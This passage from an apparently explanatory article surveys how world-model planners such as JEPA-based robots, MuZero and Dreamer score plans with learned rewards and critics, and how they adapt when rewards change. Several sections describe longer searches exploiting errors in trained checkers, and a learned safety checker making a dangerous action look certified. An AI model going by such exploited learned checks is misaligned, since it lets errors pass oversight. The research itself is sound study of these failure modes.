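Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network trained on real recordings to infer which actions would produce a given change in latent state. Suppose a plan calls for movements totaling 10, but the predicted states look like the result of movements totaling 4. The check adds a penalty based on the squared difference, here 36. The world model predicts one state for every five actions, so the check compares only the sum of the five, which is all that can be inferred from the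 states before and after them.

The check raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added only 0.2% to planning time. It gave no significant improvement where CEM already worked well. When the search on the wall task ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell to 65%. This may be because the check is also a trained network, and a longer search has more chances to find its errors.

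Frequent replanning also helps. On the wall task, CEM reached 88% without the check when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds. But replanning can only fix mistakes that the robot can undo, such as moving to the wrong side of a wall, and not ones like breaking a glass.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of searching. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a planner that follows gradients, the first 10 adjustments to a plan reduced its actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments the actual error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The model had also become useless for comparing the finished plans. It picked the best of eight 12% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 22% when the eight plans came from a network trained on recorded movements.

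The planner therefore uses that network to propose 100 plans and the world model only to choose among them, which reduced the actual error to 20.2. It still makes the final choice using the fixed distance, but the candidates now come from a trained network, so a good plan unlike anything in the recordings may never be scored.

### Changes in appearance

World models can also fail when only the scene's appearance changes. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper co-written by LeCun, tested three models on pushing a block to a target position. Changing the background colour cut the success rate of two of them from 50.8% to 6%, and of the third from 20% to 10%. The new colour doesn't alter the task or the physics, but the planner gets all its information about the scene from the encoder.

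It is unclear which accuracy test engineers could use to predict whether a plan will succeed. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to success. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on the states the planner reaches predicts success, while accuracy on the training data doesn't.

The choice of encoder makes a large difference. In simulated manipulation tasks with corrupted or partly blocked images, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that a planner using Meta's newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder completed 83 of 180 attempts, fewer than half, while planners using two encoders trained by other methods completed 1 and 12. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) changes how the world model makes predictions and raises average success with noisy images from 67% to 86%.

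### Facts that a latent state leaves out

Even a model that predicts its latent states perfectly may not support a safety rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between a state sufficient for the task and one sufficient for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action. The survey gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

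Suppose a robot has to move a mug, which contains either cold water or boiling water. The two mugs look alike on camera, so the encoder E gives them the same latent state: E(cold) = E(boiling). Any cost function c that uses only this state must then satisfy

c(E(cold)) = c(E(boiling))

No guardrail can distinguish the two mugs. The robot needs another sensor, such as a thermometer. If the camera shows steam but the encoder discards it, the robot needs a different encoder instead.

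Some evidence supports LeCun's suggestion to train the encoder to keep facts that designers know to be relevant. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a training term that ties the latent state to physical positions and motion in the scene, and planning improved on all four of their tasks. The same method might work for known hazards.

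Changes that improve task performance can also make a planner less safe. In *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), planners failed more often when similar-looking objects moved in the background. The proposed system plans more reliably because it uses a description of the task to select the relevant parts of the latent state before making predictions. But such a system could filter out bystanders, as LeCun's configurator could.

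Some safety-relevant facts survive in the latent state. In the *CriticJEPA* maze, Liu and colleagues trained a simple decoder that recovered the robot's position from latent states almost perfectly. They used it to check the planner's intermediate goals. In failed runs, 14.3% of these goals were within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs, and some were inside a wall. They used the decoder only for analysis, but a planner could use one like it to reject goals too close to a wall. To build a similar limit for people, engineers would need recordings labelled with the distance to the nearest person, and they would have to trust the world model's predictions. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that when a world model serves as a safety checker, a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified as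 safe.

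## MuZero: planning with a learned copy of the reward

A goal image can specify a task that ends in a visible arrangement of objects, but not winning at chess or scoring points in a video game. Some planners for such games apply the real reward function to the states they predict. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead plans with a learned copy of that function, as do many of its successors.

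### Programs that applied the real rule

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The program searched possible sequences of moves, using a simulator that applied the rules to work out each new position and check whether the game was over. If it was, the simulator scored the result as −1, 0 or +1 according to the rules. Most sequences stopped before the game ended, and for those a trained critic estimated the result. The critic's training target was +1 for positions from games that the program went on to win. Its estimates could be wrong, but the search used them only for unfinished games.

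Even this objective included an engineering shortcut, which was to count chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length as draws. In training, a very slow win was therefore worth no more than a draw.

AlphaZero's search also offered some protection against the critic's errors. It rated a move by averaging the critic's estimates for the positions it had explored after that move. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel out in such an average, whereas the search in traditional chess programs carries the largest error to the final decision. The protection is partial because the search explores highly rated moves most often, including those it has rated too highly.

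PETS, a planner for simulated robots, also applied a given reward function to predicted states. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained a world model of five networks. For each candidate sequence of actions, PETS simulated 20 possible futures, calculated the reward r(s, a) for every predicted state s and action a, and averaged the totals. It had no reward predictor, critic or policy. On four control tasks, it matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials.

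Using several networks reduces the effect of one network's mistake. Suppose one of the five wrongly predicts that a fall will earn 10, while the other four correctly predict 0. If the futures are divided evenly among them, the plan gets an average score of 2. The planner still overrates the fall, but by much less than if it had used only the mistaken network.

PETS could apply a coded rule because its states were lists of physical quantities, such as angles and speeds, and the simulator defined what each number meant. The list for one running robot had 17 numbers. An agent that sees only a video game's screen has no such list.

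### How MuZero searches

MuZero plans without knowing the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h is the encoder. In Atari games, it turns the last 32 screen images and actions into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g is both a world model and a reward predictor. Given a latent state and a possible action, it predicts the next latent state and the reward for that step. The prediction function f contains a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates the state's value. All three are neural networks, and DeepMind trained them together.

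To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts at the present state and moves down the tree, at every state s taking the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N / (1 + N(s, a)) × (1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652))

Q is the average result the search has found for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy's probability for the action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that state. The last factor stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very large.

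In Breakout, for example, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the search has tried three actions 16 times in total:

| Action | Q | P | Tries | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The search tries "right" next. This action has the lowest average, but that average comes from a single try. If the policy had given "right" a probability of only 0.02, its bonus would have been 0.05 and the search would have chosen a different action. The policy therefore influences which futures the planner scores at all.

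When a simulation reaches an action it hasn't tried before, g predicts the reward and the next latent state, and f evaluates that state. The program then adds up the rewards along the path and updates the averages. Suppose the first imagined action earns 0, the second earns 1, and the critic gives the state after that a value of 5. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 per step, the path is worth

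0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5 ≈ 5.97.

After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero picks an action, favouring those it tried most often. It carries out that action and starts a new search. The rewards of 0 and 1 and the value of 5 all came from trained networks, and the search did not use the game's own score.

### Where the real reward enters

The real reward arrives only after a real action. MuZero stores it, and training later compares it with the prediction. DeepMind took stretches of recorded games, ran the model through the actions that MuZero had actually taken, and adjusted all three functions to reduce

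loss = Σ [reward error(u, r) + value error(z, v) + policy error(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the present state and five imagined steps. At each one, it compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u, the predicted value v with a value target z, and the predicted policy p with π, the proportions in which the search tried each action. The last term penalizes large network weights.

In Atari games, z is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them. That estimate depends on the critic's own earlier output, so the critic learns only partly from real rewards. After training, engineers could disconnect the reward signal without changing any of MuZero's moves.

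Board games have no rewards before the end, so DeepMind left the reward error out of training and used the final result as the value target. In chess, therefore, only the critic represents the objective. MuZero's search evaluates checkmate with the critic, like any other position, and can continue past the end of the game, where the critic has been trained to keep predicting the same result. AlphaZero's search would score a winning checkmate as exactly +1, while MuZero's might score it as 0.97, or be far off if the position is unlike those in training.

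| Program | What scores an imagined step | What estimates the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules, when a game ends | A trained critic |
| PETS | A given reward function | Nothing |
| MuZero in Atari | A trained reward predictor | A trained critic |
| MuZero in board games | Nothing | A trained critic, even after the game ends |

A learned copy of the reward can be incomplete. The format that MuZero uses for Atari rewards and values can't represent anything above about 58,700 points. More importantly, the reward predictor can only learn from rewards that the agent has received. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753 and R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, scored 2,061. A coded reward function could at least have assigned points to a predicted state in which the agent collects treasure, provided the world model could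 predict such a state.

The copy was still good enough for MuZero to beat R2D2 in 42 of 57 Atari games and slightly exceed AlphaZero at Go. In Go, MuZero also kept improving when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

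### A model that predicts only what affects the score

MuZero's predicted next state only has to lead to correct rewards, values and policies. The loss doesn't require the model to predict the next image or the true state of the game, and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the predicted next state has no training target of its own. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

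A delivery robot that earns rewards for fast deliveries might sometimes pass a bench where somebody may be asleep. If the sleeper makes no difference to rewards, values or the best action, the encoder can give the occupied and the empty bench the same latent state without increasing the loss. This saves capacity for things that matter to the task. But if a programmer later wrote a rule against waking people, the latent state might not contain the information needed to apply it. The video encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC can also lose details, but the robot's task doesn't affect which ones.

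Researchers call a model value equivalent if it predicts the correct total reward, whether or not its states match real ones. A model can have this property for some policies and not for others. Suppose turning left at a junction earns 5 and turning right earns 8, but the model predicts 5 for left and 2 for right. The model is value equivalent for a robot that always turns left, but a planner using it will never discover that right is better. Planning is certain to find the best behaviour only if the model is correct about every policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. MuZero's training data come from its own play, so training doesn't guarantee that its model is correct about all these policies.

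### How well the model judges unfamiliar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the model falls short. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they calculated

error = |actual total reward − predicted total reward|

with later rewards discounted as usual. The measure leaves out the critic, so it tests the world model and the reward predictor together. It can't show whether the model imagined the wrong state or gave the right state the wrong reward.

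On the agents' own behaviour, predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost perfect, but errors grew with the number of steps. They grew even though no test went further ahead than the training had, which was ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout.

The researchers then tested every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later. In the pole and landing tasks, the early models' estimates were badly wrong. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards. A planner can't find better behaviour by searching longer if its model doesn't predict that the behaviour is better.

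To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues replaced the critic with random play inside the model and ran the search without the policy's guidance. In the pole task, this search did much worse than the same search using the real environment. In the other two tasks, it failed completely. When they restored the policy's guidance and ran enough simulations, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. They think the policy helps partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. MuZero may therefore do well partly because it rarely searches actions for which its copy of the reward is wrong.

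These were three fairly simple tasks without randomness, and He and colleagues warn against extending the results to models with additional training terms. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied such models in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures and, for Atari games, also trained predicted states to match encoded ones. In Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the decoded positions followed the real game even after long simulations. In Atari games, the decoded pictures became inaccurate after about five steps, the number used in training.

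In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even before the model had simulated any steps, yet the agent scored about 359 points. The latent state may still have contained information about the ball that the decoder failed to extract. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects some of the model's errors, although very large searches made play worse. The robot planners that follow a goal image also do worse when they search for too long.

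Random events can distort the critic as well. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that minimising MuZero's value loss can produce wrong values even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A perfect model will often sample heads when the real coin lands tails, and training then compares the value of the sampled state with the result of the real one. This pulls both estimates towards 5. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model always predicts a single outcome, but such a model can't represent the coin toss.

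### Where later systems put the reward

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which keeps the reward inside the trained model but predicts the total reward over several steps instead of a separate reward for each. In the table-tennis game Pong, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to say at which step the point will be lost. A prediction of −1 at step 3 is wrong if the loss comes at step 4, but the total over five steps is −1 either way.

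Ye and colleagues also found that rewards, values and policies provide too little information to train a world model from limited data. They added a term that trains each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next real image. This makes the model more likely to represent the person on the bench, but doesn't guarantee it. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's median score across a set of Atari games was 109% of the human level.

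Most of MuZero's successors still learn the reward. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to continuous movements, such as a robot's, and trains the reward, value and policy predictions together. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) and *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also use trained networks to predict the reward, but they represent a scene as separate objects, which might make a latent state easier for people to interpret.

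In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (autumn 2026) froze the reward predictor before the agent started work. They first trained an encoder and a world model, then froze the encoder and trained the reward predictor, a network that predicts the task score from the encoder's latent states. When the agent later met a changed environment, in which its actions had different effects, only the world model kept learning. The planner could therefore improve only through better predictions, because the way it valued them was fixed.

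In eight such changes across four simulated tasks, 500 episodes of further learning reduced the world model's prediction error by 83% on average. The average planning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.267 to 0.678 at each task's best checkpoint, and averaged 0.571 over the whole learning period.

Freezing the reward predictor in JEPA-TTT stops it from drifting, but also means its errors are never corrected. MuZero's predictor receives real rewards as long as training continues, whereas JEPA-TTT's receives none after it is frozen. If the changed environment leads the agent into scenes unlike those in the original data, the predictions can stay wrong indefinitely. The experiments test only part of this risk, because Zhang and colleagues didn't change the task or how the camera showed it.

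The reward can also be written as readable code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the written rules of a game and some records of random play. The model wrote a Python program containing the rules for moves, the conditions for ending the game, and the reward function. Automatic tests compared the program with the recorded games, and the model revised the code when a test failed. A tree search then used the finished program to plan moves. The resulting agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model choosing its moves directly, in 9 of 10 games.

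During play, this reward function is as fixed as AlphaZero's, and a programmer can read it. The language model can also write a critic in code to speed up the search. Lehrach and colleagues had no correct values to test these critics against, so they generated several and kept the one that won a tournament.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the rules are right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) distinguishes how accurately a model predicts from whether it is adequate for play. In its Connect Four experiments, a search using code that had passed every test beat the language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. But suppose none of the recorded games had ended with a diagonal line of four. Code that omitted diagonals would pass every test, and the planner would let its opponent complete one. Anyone who read the reward function could spot the omission, but nobody could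 find such an error by reading the weights of MuZero's reward predictor.

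## Dreamer, and what agents do when the reward changes

Dreamer, a series of agents developed mainly by Danijar Hafner, also learns a copy of the reward. MuZero searches imagined futures before each move, whereas Dreamer uses them only to train a policy, which then acts without planning. If the reward later changes, Dreamer's behaviour changes only after its reward predictor, critic and policy have adjusted to the new reward. Researchers have tested how well several agents adapt to a changed reward, and most did badly.

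### How DreamerV3 learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its world model is recurrent, meaning that it carries a running summary h from each step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here a is the agent's action and z is a compact code for what the agent senses. The latent state consists of h and z. When the agent acts, an encoder computes z from the camera image and h. An imagined step has no image, so another network predicts z from h alone.

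Three small output networks, called heads, read the latent state. A decoder reconstructs the image, a reward predictor estimates the reward, and a continuation head estimates whether the episode will go on. Training reduces

loss = reconstruction error + reward error + continuation error + dynamics error + 0.1 × representation error

The dynamics error measures how far the guessed z is from the encoder's z, and the representation error pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to guess. The whole world model learns from this sum, so the reward error shapes the latent state. To find out how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on a set of 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstructing the input and much less on predicting rewards and values.

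This makes DreamerV3's latent state more useful than MuZero's for a rule added later. A person asleep on a bench is part of the image, so the decoder needs information about them to reconstruct it, even if no reward depends on them. The latent state is less likely to keep small details, because an encoder that leaves out a two-pixel warning light adds very little to the reconstruction error.

To train the policy, the world model starts from a remembered situation and generates a sequence of 16 imagined steps, with the policy choosing the actions. The reward predictor scores each step. The critic then learns to predict the return

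Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where r is the predicted reward, c is the predicted continuation, v is the critic's own estimate and γ is a discount of 0.997. At the last imagined step, R is simply v. A λ close to 1 gives more weight to the imagined rewards, and a lower λ gives more to the critic. Training makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic expected.

The critic also learns, with less weight, from recorded sequences with real rewards, but the policy learns only from imagined sequences. Suppose the reward predictor wrongly gives the delivery robot 1 point for standing near the lifts. It can then reward the policy for going there in many imagined sequences before the robot next visits the lifts and receives a real reward of 0.

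Hafner and colleagues also tested DreamerV3 in Minecraft, a video game where players dig up materials and craft tools. Each agent earned 1 point for each of 12 items leading up to a diamond, with 0.01 points subtracted for each heart of health it lost and added for each heart it recovered. The health term resembles a very weak version of the pain drive in LeCun's intrinsic cost, since one new item makes up for 100 lost hearts. All ten agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples.

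### Dreamer 4 and its frozen parts

DreamerV3 learned by playing. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted an agent that could learn without acting in the real environment, because a half-trained robot can be dangerous. They trained Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Different parts learn in different phases:

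| Part | Phase 1: video | Phase 2: tasks | Phase 3: imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Learns first, then frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| World model | Learns | Learns | Frozen |
| Reward predictor | Not yet added | Learns from labelled recordings | Frozen |
| Policy | Not yet added | Learns to copy the players | Learns from predicted rewards |
| Critic | Not yet added | Not yet added | Learns from predicted rewards |

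The world model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. In phase 2, the researchers add inputs called agent tokens, which encode the current task, such as mining iron. The reward and policy heads read the network's output at these tokens. The tokens can use information about the images and actions, but the part of the network that predicts images can't use the tokens. Otherwise, the world model might learn that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to find one.

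This keeps the task out of the predictions, but the reward predictor isn't completely separate from the world model, because during phase 2 the reward error can still adjust weights that the two share. The researchers have already frozen the encoder by then, so unlike in DreamerV3, the reward doesn't affect how the agent encodes an image.

When training the world model to predict video, Hafner and colleagues took another precaution and left out the half of the phase 2 recordings that showed players completing one of the tasks. Training on too many successes could make the model's predictions overly optimistic, and a policy that practised in them would learn that almost any action leads to success.

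In phase 3, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that copied the players. The frozen reward predictor learned from human play and might misjudge very different behaviour, so the penalty probably also helps keep its predictions accurate.

The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games and gave it a fixed series of tasks leading to the diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The diamond figure is low partly because the agent had to use the mouse and keyboard like a person, whereas DreamerV3 had ready-made crafting actions and could break blocks faster.

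On the project's website, Hafner and colleagues report that the reward predictor also recognizes success in imagined scenes, but they don't give an error rate there. An error rate would be useful because the tasks mostly involve obtaining items, and they write in the paper that items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

People can change Dreamer 4's goal by giving it a different task, but only one of the 20 tasks used in training. In late November 2026, Hafner's website still listed Dreamer 4 as the newest version. Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, a robotics company.

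### Changing one reward

Neuroscientists test whether an animal plans with a model of its surroundings by changing something in one place and seeing whether the animal's behaviour changes elsewhere. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this into a test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends:

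| Stage | Where the agent starts | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| Second training | Only near T1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test | Away from T1 | 1 | 2 |

All other rewards are 0. In the second stage, the agent isn't told that the reward has changed, and a one-way passage keeps it near T1, so it receives the reduced reward but can't revisit anything else.

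In one version, the discount is 0.97 per step. For an agent ten steps from each goal, T1 is at first worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95 and T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁰ = 1.47. After the change, T1 is worth 0.74, so the agent should turn round and go to T2, even though nothing has changed at its current location.

An agent with a separate coded reward should pass this test at once. Engineers change the 4 to a 1 in the code. The planner simulates both routes, applies the new rule to the predicted arrivals, gets 0.74 for T1 and 1.47 for T2, and chooses T2. The world model needs no further training because the routes haven't changed, and the agent doesn't need to visit T1.

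This works only if the planner simulates far enough ahead or recalculates the value of every state. Suppose it simulates five steps and uses a critic trained on the old reward to estimate the value of what follows. Neither goal is within five steps, so the new rule returns 0 along both routes. The critic still assigns 4 × 0.97⁵ = 3.43 to the position on the way to T1 and only 1.72 to the one on the way to T2. The agent therefore goes to T1, although its reward code is correct.

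Van Seijen and colleagues measured the delay in adapting with

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where f is the share of test runs that reach T2 in time and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. Between tests the agent continues training, now with access to the whole environment. An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and then passes has a regret of 2,000. In a simple grid of 100 squares, the results were:

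| Agent | Regret |
|---|---|
| Learned model, recalculates the value of every square | 0 |
| Same model, updates only the value of its current square | 1,720 |
| Sarsa, a model-free method | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, another model-free method | 39,520 |

The agent with zero regret still passed when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly. It learned its reward, but kept a separate entry for each square, so correcting the entry for T1 couldn't change the one for T2. The LoCA studies concentrated on agents that learn their rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues mention PETS, the planner with a given reward function, but they treat the given reward as a limitation and didn't test PETS. The claim that an agent with a hand-coded reward would pass is therefore a deduction from how planning works, supported by the grid results.

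### Which agents failed

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on a task in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa but not immediately, and doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference. They also tried PlaNet, an earlier agent by Hafner and colleagues, but it couldn't learn the original task.

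Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to a pass or fail. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible score from starting points throughout the environment while its training is still confined to the area around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, on a simulated two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets using camera images. Both agents learned the first task and failed after the change.

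PlaNet plans before each action and doesn't rely on a critic to estimate later rewards, so an outdated critic can't explain why it failed the test. A planner can fail just because its world model and learned reward are wrong.

### Four causes

One cause is old data. These agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. After the change, the buffer still contains many visits to T1 with a reward of 4. Suppose the reward predictor learns the average of the stored rewards, and a share p of the records are old. It then predicts

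4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

When the buffer contains equal numbers of old and new records, the predicted reward at T1 is 2.5. The reward at T2 is 2, so an agent equally far from both goals still chooses T1. The prediction for T1 falls below 2 only when the buffer contains more than twice as many new records as old ones.

Old data in the buffer preserves the outdated reward, so Wan and colleagues tried clearing the buffer between stages and refilling it with 50 new episodes. DreamerV2 then predicted the correct reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong, even though the rewards there had not changed. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training on one area can overwrite what it learned about another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

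The critic can also be out of date. In the grid, an agent that updated only the value of its current square learned that the area near T1 was worth less, but kept the old values everywhere else. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero trains its critic only on situations from games it has played.

The world model itself can depend on the old goal. Predicting two steps ahead from a single action requires an assumption about the agent's second action. If the agent has always headed for T1, the model learns to predict a second step towards T1, and keeps predicting it after T1 has lost most of its value. In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, regret was 1,680 with a model that predicted one step at a time, 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model. The longer predictions helped when the agents learned a single task from scratch, so a benchmark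 with one unchanging reward would have favoured them.

An agent that only partly adapts to a changed reward can do worse than one that doesn't adapt at all. In Wan and colleagues' version of the grid, Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two model-based agents stopped going to T1 but didn't learn to go to T2. They mostly moved back and forth between the goals and received no reward.

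### Repairs to the memory

Wan and colleagues built one agent that passed the hill task. It used a simpler model, in which learning about one situation affects only a few others, and it planned from recently visited situations. When they replaced the simple model with neural networks, the agent failed.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, got neural networks to pass by changing which records the agent deletes from its replay buffer. When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest record. Theirs discards the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, so new records of T1 replace older records of T1, and the records of T2 survive. A separate network, trained at the start and then frozen, determines which situations are close together.

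With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a third agent called deep Dyna-Q came close to the best possible score. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it predicted the new reward correctly but forgot T2.

For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the method deletes only the outdated reward from a record and keeps the images and actions. The world model can still learn from the old sequence because the environment works the same way as before. The method therefore treats knowledge of the world and knowledge of the reward separately, even though the same network learns both.

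Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. The arm needed about 25 actions to reach a target, and they warn that longer tasks might also require better planning. If the environment's layout changed, the frozen network's estimates of which situations were close together could be wrong.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divide the environment among several models. When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward in one part of the environment, the agent clears the old data for that part and updates only the model responsible for it. They report that deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer can adapt with this method. They also designed harder tests with random variation in the rewards and a slippery area around T1.

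The agent divides the environment by grouping situations with similar rewards. This suits LoCA, where the rewards are 4, 2 and 0. It might work less well in a building with two loading bays that both give a reward of 4, because the agent could group them together and discard good data about one bay when the reward changed at the other.

The repair is simpler if the reward is written in code, even for an agent that plans with a learned copy of that reward. Engineers could apply the new rule to every stored experience, changing each old reward of 4 at T1 to 1 and leaving the reward at T2 at 2. The predictor would then have no conflicting records, and no gaps in its data that could make it forget. The records would have to contain the information the rule uses, and Dreamer's critic and policy would still need more training on imagined experience before its behaviour changed.

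### Newer agents

No published LoCA test of Dreamer 4 seems to exist, and there is no clear result for an unmodified DreamerV3. The closest experiments change something else or don't confine the agent to one area. In *Mars* (2024), a DreamerV3 agent trained in the survival game Crafter earned an average reward of 11.5 in the normal game, 5.3 with altered terrain, and 1.2 when the rules for survival and completing tasks also changed. This shows that DreamerV3 adapts poorly to new rules, but it doesn't show whether DreamerV3 can adapt to a new reward.

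*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changes the reward by giving simulated running robots a new target speed. It examines where an unmodified Dreamer agent fails and tries giving the reward error more weight, in case the much larger observations were outweighing it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that Dreamer's world model, critic and policy respond differently to a change because they learn from different signals. It argues that drawing training data evenly from memory may be a poor choice after a sudden change.

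DreamerV3 still draws much of its training data this way, from a larger buffer than DreamerV2's, although each batch also includes the newest experience. Old rewards would probably keep interfering with new ones. Dreamer 4 has a different problem, because its reward predictor stops learning before the policy starts practising in imagination. If the reward changed after training, the agent couldn't learn about the change by itself. Engineers would have to relabel the recordings, retrain the reward predictor and repeat the practice in imagination. They wouldn't need new recordings if the existing ones already showed what the new reward depended on.

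## Policies trained to imitate a planner

Dreamer's policy learns from imagined rewards, whereas an amortized policy learns to copy a planner's choices, a kind of training called distillation. If engineers correct the cost or reward function, the planner can change its behaviour at once, but the amortized policy changes only after further training.

### From planning to habit

LeCun proposes distillation because planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, which can work on just one task at a time. Mode-2 planning runs the world model repeatedly. A Mode-1 policy needs only one pass through a network, and the agent can run several policies at once. The delivery robot could use a policy to follow a familiar corridor while it plans how to get a parcel into a crowded lift.

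The agent first plans in Mode-2, which produces a sequence of best actions ǎ[0], …, ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy A to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where s[t] is the latent state at step t and D measures the difference between two actions. Suppose D is the squared difference in steering angle. If the planner steers 10 degrees to the left and the policy steers 4, the loss is 36, and training moves the policy towards 10.

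AlphaZero distils its search throughout training. Silver and colleagues adjusted its network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

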